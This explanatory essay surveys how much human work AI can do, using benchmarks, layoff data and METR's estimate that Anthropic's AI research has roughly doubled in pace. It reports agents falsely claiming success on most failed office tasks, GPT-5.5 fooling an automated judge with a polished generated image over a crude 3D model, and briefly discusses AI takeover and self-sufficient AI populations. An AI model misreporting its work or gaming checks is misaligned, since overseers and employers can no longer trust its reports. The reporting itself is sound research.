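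AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when the sector can produce anything at all without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner worsens the play unless they defer to the machine on every move.

The table shows output in a sector that normally produces 100 units. The farming figures follow Cotra's description, with ordinary machines in place of AI. The other figures are invented.

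| Situation | Output without people | Output without the AI or machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Just past adequacy | 3 | 60 |
| Just past parity | 45 | 40 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 10 |

Farming would lose over 90% of its output without machines and 100% without people. These losses add up to more than 100% because machines and people depend on each other, so we could not measure how much farm work machines have taken over by subtracting the human contribution from the total.

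These thresholds include work that lists of tasks tend to omit, such as noticing that a project has gone wrong. In the imaginary economy, AI could do 80% of computer work and still not be adequate, if every project needed one of the seven hours that only people could do. But AI that ran a sector at 3% of its normal output would be adequate, although no employer would choose it over people.

Cotra had earlier used the same kind of comparison to define full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff with its progress slowing by less than 25%. This threshold is somewhat beyond parity. She admits that the 25% is arbitrary, but anyone who disagrees can name a different percentage, while a phrase like "highly autonomous" is harder to adjust.

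A serious difficulty with this test is that nobody is likely to run it. Cotra thinks that if AI agents had to do all AI research themselves, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't certain, and she expects nobody to notice when agents reach adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely do it. A company could try a smaller version by giving agents one isolated project for three months with no human help. The length of the trial would matter, since agents might follow plans that people had left behind and fail only when those ran out. Cotra's definitions do not specify a length of time.

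Another weakness of parity is that AI could reach it because people become less capable. The second Huxiu essay describes how this might happen. Companies redesign their work around AI, stop hiring beginners and let their manual procedures lapse, until they can no longer operate without the software. If losing the AI would stop a sector completely, AI that reaches adequacy also reaches parity, because losing the people would no longer stop the sector completely. A small improvement in the AI could then move the sector past both thresholds at once.

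Even supremacy does not mean people have lost their jobs. Professional chess players still earn a living because audiences pay to watch humans play. The survey organisers explicitly excluded such cases, but Cotra's thresholds exclude them only if we measure a sector's output regardless of who produced it.

### A self-sufficient AI population

Another of Cotra's milestones is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, with all the machinery they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she proposed in Planned Obsolescence that forecasters should predict when one will exist.

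At first, the systems might become more efficient and so run more copies of themselves on the chips they already had. Eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to repair whatever broke and find substitutes for materials that ran out.

Changes in what people do for pay largely don't affect this milestone, because physics and engineering determine what it takes to keep the chips running. The milestone also makes disagreements easier to see. Cotra thinks phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" let people assume they agree when they don't. She put the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within ten years at above 50%, and suspected that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

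As a test of replacing human labour, however, Cotra's milestone is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. AI would fail the test if it took over nearly every office job but people still ran the mines. A population of machines that could maintain itself would pass, even if it were useless at teaching children. The milestone is also a poor warning of AI takeover. Cotra designed it with takeover in mind, but she accepts that AI systems might take control while still relying on people for physical work, and she says precautions should not wait for the milestone.

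The test also depends on adoption. AI that could operate every mine and power station would not count as self-sufficient until someone had built enough robots and put it in charge. Cotra regards this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and that AI companies could take over slow suppliers' work. This is plausible for AI laboratories and chip designers, but less convincing for mines and power stations, where safety rules are strict and a new site can take many years to approve and build.

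## How much human work AI can do and has replaced

Several research groups have tested AI on work that people are normally paid to do. By 2026, the best scores on these tests ranged from about 16% to about 85%. The low and high scores can both be accurate because the tests measure different things. By then, companies had blamed AI for less than 1% of US layoffs since 2023.

### Freelance projects

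*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on the kind of work that clients give freelancers. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They kept 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and in another, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

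For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether the AI passes. It passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Nearly finished work gets no credit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between the evaluators.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Much of the failed work looked amateurish, and over a third of it was incomplete. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate is probably higher now.

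Some of the improvement came from the set-up. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original tests.

That budget matters because feasibility includes cost. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the professionals' average price. The client would also have had to work out which projects were acceptable. The actual cost was lower because most attempts finished under budget, and a sensible client would reduce it further by using AI only for the kinds of work it usually gets right.

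### Expert work compared blind

AI does much better on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), which covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's product with a professional's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

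In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Office routines and specialist projects

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out an office routine that involves several programs. Shepard and Salimans built simulated versions of 47 common applications, including email, calendars and customer databases. They work for Zapier, which sells software for connecting such applications.

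Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent learns that a sale to Meridian Corp has closed and must record it and notify the right team. The database contains three customers with similar names, the spreadsheet lists both an old exchange rate and a current one, and the rules about whom to notify are in an email that the agent has to find. A serious complaint is still open under the customer's parent company, so the support team needs to know too. The agent passes only if the final records satisfy six checks, three of which confirm that it did not email the wrong people.

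In April 2026, the best model passed 9.9% of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 41.4% for Astra in September. By early December, the highest model scores in six business functions ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

These figures do not mean that Astra could do 41.4% of office work, because Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models solved them too easily, by adding misleading records and conflicting rules. On a set of simple tasks that they left out of the score, even a small, cheap model succeeded 97% of the time.

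Agents' Last Exam uses longer and more specialised work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The projects cover 55 fields of computer-based work. One project is to take a running cheetah from one video and insert it convincingly into footage of a race. Software checks most of the results against the expert's version. In the original tests, the best agent fully completed 24% of the public projects and none of those in the hardest group.

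OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on this test, but does not say whether that is the share of projects completed or the average mark, which includes partial credit. The figure is probably closer to the average mark, because OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, while Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 fully completed only 22% of projects and had an average mark of about 40%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both measures on a revised set of 122 projects. Astra completed 42.6% of them and had an average mark of 73.1%.

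| Test | What counts as success | Best early result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the whole project | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8%, Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts rate the product as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| AutomationBench | The final records pass every check | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4%, Astra (September 2026) |
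| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks on a project | 24.0% (original set) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (revised set) |

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This is partly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit models trained on text and code. The Remote Labor Index has far more architecture, animation and product design, which require an agent to use specialised graphical software and detect visual errors in the result.

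The Center for AI Safety found that AI models' success on Remote Labor Index projects did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. The models could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

How completely the task is specified matters more. A GDPval task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model produces one finished product. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that tasks on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores on them would not show that AI could automate whole professions. Even in the freelance projects, somebody has already worked out what the client wants and written it down, which is a large part of the work in many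 jobs.

The Remote Labor Index, which covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, also leaves out projects that require talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. An agent that does well on it might still work badly with a client who keeps changing the brief. But Mazeika and colleagues also excluded some work that AI does well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusions make AI look better or worse.

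Average quality also differs from reliability. On *AutomationBench-AA*, Artificial Analysis' version of the office test that gives partial credit, the best models complete 94% of the objectives. At that rate, an agent would fully complete a six-objective task only 69% of the time if its failures were independent, close to the best scores under Zapier's strict marking.

The same arithmetic can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. If the chance of completing each objective rises from 70% to 87%, the chance of completing all six rises from 12% to 43%. Scores on AutomationBench improved by about that much between April and September. This effect may explain why strict tests show jumps while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found mostly steady improvement. The paper is based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000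 text-based tasks from a wide range of jobs.

Failures cost more when nobody notices them. In the April tests, Shepard and Salimans found that agents usually reported success on tasks they had failed: 72% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7, 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An employer who cannot trust these reports has to pay someone to check all the work, including what the agent did correctly.

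Another AI may not be able to check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators about older models. The judge then estimated GPT-5.5's pass rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

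Some of these tests also set a higher standard than an employer would. The Remote Labor Index uses a professional's version as the standard, so that version passes automatically. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of it, so human-level performance is probably below 100%. GDPval has the opposite weakness, because winning most comparisons does not show how bad the losing work is. An employer would soon dismiss a lawyer who occasionally invented a case, even if the lawyer's drafts were usually excellent.

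### Layoffs and unemployment

Many people use AI without it replacing anyone. Generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market release, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Adoption figures like this one are very weak evidence of how much work employers have handed over to AI.

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, while hiring stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The fall is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, which exceeds 100,000 jobs. Unemployment this low is hard to reconcile with mass replacement, but replacement on a smaller scale would not show up in the rate. A translator who loses her clients and takes a warehouse job still counts as employed, and a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring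 counts as unemployed only if he is looking for work.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies attributed about 0.3% of the total to AI.

The pace of job cuts attributed to AI has increased. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, nearly half of the cuts came in one-seventh of the period. Even then, AI accounted for only about 1% of layoffs.

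Companies can overstate or understate how many jobs they have cut because of AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is replacing staff with AI than that its sales are falling. An employer that uses AI instead of replacing people who leave also cuts jobs without laying anyone off. Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so the AI boom may so far have created more jobs than companies say it has eliminated. However, people who lose jobs in fields such as graphic design may not have the skills for construction work.

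### Young workers and hiring

If employers stop hiring before they lay people off, beginners will be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could plausibly do or help with. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in a similar way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

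Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared companies instead of occupations. They had data on 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Adopters had mostly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than dismissing them, so most of this decline would not appear in Goldman's count.

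Two other studies found hardly any effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of US occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared, and found no discernible disruption. Both results are compatible with a real decline among young workers, since a small group can do badly without moving the average much. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much office work.

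Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, but it was also among the most vulnerable to rising rates after a hiring boom. Junior employment also began to weaken when few companies were making serious use of language models, which AI does not easily explain.

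Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the pattern remains when they exclude technology companies and compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. A shock that hits every job at a firm equally cannot explain a difference between those jobs. But higher interest rates could still hit the exposed jobs harder, because a firm short of money might postpone new software projects and keep its receptionists. Lichtinger and Hosseini's study has a similar problem, because firms that advertise for AI specialists may already have been planning to hire fewer beginners.

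In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into the most exposed occupations. There is therefore fairly good evidence that opportunities for beginners have shrunk in exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

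### Delay, overstatement or help

The effects on employment look small compared with the benchmark scores. The simplest explanation is that companies have hardly had time to reorganise their work around abilities that are only months old. When managers set their budgets for 2026, the best agent could complete about one freelance project in forty. Employment in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the eventual effect of models released that autumn.

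The benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do at work. An agent that passes tests with complete instructions could fail in an office where many of the instructions are unwritten. If so, more time will not close the gap between test results and performance at work, and some companies that dismissed staff will have to rehire them.

Alternatively, AI may do part of each job and make the people doing the rest more productive. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, presents progress on the Remote Labor Index as a contest between growing AI capability and growing human comparative advantage. The effect on jobs then depends on demand. Suppose an animator needs ten hours to make an advertisement, AI cuts this to five, and the price falls by half. If customers order twice as many advertisements, animators' total hours stay the same. If they order only 50% more, total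 hours fall by a quarter.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations if they had records of AI use, output and staffing from the same firms over several years.

| Explanation | What should happen at firms that adopt AI early | What agents should achieve in real workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Staff per unit of output falls, and later adopters follow the same path | Results close to their benchmark scores |
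| Overstated benchmarks | Output per worker barely rises; some firms abandon projects or rehire | Results well below their benchmark scores |
| AI that complements workers | Output per worker rises, while staff numbers hold steady or grow | Good results on parts of jobs, with people doing the rest |

Delay and complementarity would look alike at first, since output per worker rises in both cases, and telling them apart would take several years of staffing data. A company could detect overstatement sooner by giving agents to some randomly chosen teams and not to others, then counting how much of the work customers accept and how many hours people spend correcting it. But most companies that sell or buy AI have little incentive to publish disappointing results.

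Freelance platforms offer another test, because their contracts are short and clients can switch to AI at once. If the Remote Labor Index is a good guide, demand for freelancers should fall most in the categories where AI passes most often. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found a small early effect of this kind on Upwork, where the earnings of writers and editors fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release. Clients can replace freelancers without reorganising their companies, so a much larger fall by now would support the view that ordinary employees are protected by the time companies take to reorganise.

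### Whether this counts as "at scale"

If the three-condition definition requires adoption, AI did not meet it by late 2026 under any of these explanations. The 208,000 attributed layoffs are about 0.1% of the US workforce. Even if companies admitted to only a tenth of the true number, the share would be little more than 1%. If adoption is only delayed, AI could meet the condition later without improving, but if benchmarks overstate its abilities, it would have to improve first. If AI mainly complements workers, it might never meet the condition, however useful it becomes.

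Whether AI could feasibly do human work at scale is harder to judge. Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. If Fable 5's 15.8% success rate on freelance projects applied to all the work in those jobs, AI could do about 6% of US work, equivalent to the labour of more than nine million people. That would be "at scale" by most standards. But the freelance projects are not a representative sample of remote jobs, and the calculation assumes that employers can separate the work AI does well from the rest.

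If the delay explanation is right, AI may already be able to replace workers at scale in some occupations. If either of the other two is right, the nine million figure is misleading, either because agents would fail in real offices or because the work they can do is scattered across jobs that still need a person. None of the four benchmarks has an agent work in a job for months, and in the closest public trials, Andon Labs' café and shop, the agents were losing money.

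## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Few employers rely on agents as heavily as the companies that build them. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. AI researchers are such a small part of the workforce that replacing them would hardly affect employment, but their work matters most for the condition that AI improves itself.

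### Four degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. According to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some AI companies apply the term to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, while others require the AI to work with full autonomy. The table separates four degrees of AI involvement.

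| Degree | What AI does | What people still do | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code | Writes programs to order | Choose the idea, design the test and judge the result | Routine at leading companies |
| AI runs experiments | Takes a well-defined question, sets up the test, fixes faults and reports back | Choose the question and step in when the work goes wrong | Common, with frequent human help |
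| AI chooses what to study | Proposes directions, ranks them and allocates computing power | Set broad goals, and approve or stop the work | Little sign of it |
| The loop runs without people | Everything, including training and testing its successor | Nothing | No company reports it |

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone still had to intervene at least once in more than half of them. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic meant by this that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision.

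There is much less evidence of AI choosing what to study. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Plans are short, so counting words would understate how much the agents contribute to them, but OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. AI does show some ability to judge research ideas, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks.

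The three-condition definition does not specify how much a system must contribute to AI development. If writing code were enough, the condition would exclude almost nothing. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Associated Press that, for years, people have used each generation of models to write code for the next. Requiring the process to run without people would exclude too much, because a company's decision to keep supervisors should not determine whether its system is AGI. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has said people will keep overseeing the process there.

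The condition makes most sense if it requires AI to choose what to study, with people free to approve or stop the work. An AI that picks the question and judges the answer has improved itself, whereas one that leaves both to a researcher has only helped. No published evidence shows that any system had reached this degree of autonomy by late 2026. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the separate question of whether research would continue at all if the people left.

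Giving AI agents more autonomy does not always speed up research. A laboratory whose agents only run experiments, but run a hundred at once, could easily make faster progress than one whose agents choose their own projects but pick poor ones.

### From lines of code to better models

Claims that AI is speeding up research may refer to the share of code that AI writes, the time each person saves, the amount of research that gets done, or how quickly models become more capable. The share of code is the easiest to measure, but an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly models become more capable.

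Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, including ten hours of coding. AI then does 90% of the coding, leaving her one hour, but checking its code takes her three hours. This saves her six hours, or 15% of her week. If she uses them for research, she does about 1.18 times as much work as before (40 ÷ 34).

The researcher's experiments also need chips, and she has no more of those than before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. If computing power stays fixed, research output rises with the square root of labour, so 18% more labour raises output by about 8% (√1.18 ≈ 1.08). AI progress comes from better algorithms and from the additional computing power that companies use to train their models each year. If each source normally contributes half, 8% more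 research output makes capabilities advance about 4% faster.

| Quantity | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | From zero to 90% |
| Time saved per person | 15% of the week |
| Research output | 8% more |
| Pace of capability progress | 4% faster |

The example understates what AI could do in late 2026, when agents also ran experiments and fixed faults, but it shows why a company's code output is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

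The number of experiments is a better measure, though far from perfect. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI also found signs of saved time in the sessions that several of its teams held to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI still expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

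### What trials with developers found

People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, collected 246 real tasks, and decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

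The developers knew their projects very well, so the tools could add little to their knowledge, and they spent some time writing instructions and checking the answers. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up materially.

The follow-up also showed that this kind of trial was becoming unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to do the work without it. Suppose AI would halve the time needed for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the other five. If she submits only the other five, the trial will find no effect. Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much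 they got done. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

The gap between what developers believed and what happened in 2025 is still a reason to distrust staff surveys. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR concluded that the company's survey of how its employees used models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

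### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR next looked for evidence that did not depend on employees' impressions. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examining Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the fullest public summary, reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

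METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. Its main analysis implies that in the year after that date, Anthropic made progress that would have taken nearly two years at the old rate.

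| Method | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; between 1.3 and 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9; 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of method | From 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration was not real. Leading models also get nearly full marks on many of the tests behind AECI, which makes further progress harder to measure.

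METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would still have risen by 20% without AI. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

This acceleration happened with people still doing part of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because an obstacle might not appear until research goes faster, and readers cannot check the analysis.

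### What Anthropic removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

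The aim is plausible, since a rival would like to know which parts of Anthropic's research were going fastest. But it leaves outsiders with only the index to examine, and METR's confidence came largely from something else, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

Several facts bear on that decision. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did let it use its models for free, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, which makes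 it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and investors may welcome news of faster progress, but the company's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Before METR's assessment, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested less dramatic reasons for a jump in Anthropic's scores. Anthropic had lagged on the index and might have just caught up. It might also have trained one unusually large model, Claude Mythos, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress.

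METR's confidence about training compute counts against the second suggestion, at least as a full explanation. Mowshowitz points out that, once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data can't be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace before or after, although that explanation fits the released models.

A combination of a one-time jump and a faster pace is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump happens once, whereas a faster pace keeps adding to the total every month. If the reader is right, future gains from AI assistance will be smaller than a doubling of the pace suggests, though still substantial.

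Another doubt is that benchmark tasks are more clearly specified than much real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Models can therefore improve quickly on an index while remaining much less reliable at the work of improving models. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests may have been impossible, which would make the comparison unfair to the AI. He also had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two.

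### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works backwards, step by step, from capability to labour and concludes that, if METR's estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than a doubling suggests. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose that more training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling the pace means going from two units to four. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so it still contributes one unit, and algorithms have to improve three times as fast to contribute the other three. Cotra puts the figure for algorithms at about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In her model, research output rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour has to rise by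 the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, which brings her estimate of the labour needed to roughly 10 times.

She means that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from each researcher now having the output of a ten-person team, whose members would spend much of their time coordinating.

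Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the figure of 10. The agreement is weak support, because the developers in METR's trial were so wrong about their own speed. The figure of 10 is also very sensitive to labour's share of research output. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need about four times as much labour if that share were two-thirds instead of half, and about 16 times as much if it were one-third.

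The doubling matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate supports her, but it falls almost exactly on the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

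METR had reached a similar view of slightly older models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

A month before METR published its estimate, Google DeepMind came to nearly the opposite conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal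 index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend. Google credited this to more computing power and its own increased investment.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He meant that AI helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find faults. The article notes that he did not claim this process runs on its own.

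| | METR on Anthropic | Google's October report | Kavukcuoglu's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgement | Outside evaluators with internal data | The company | The head of the laboratory |
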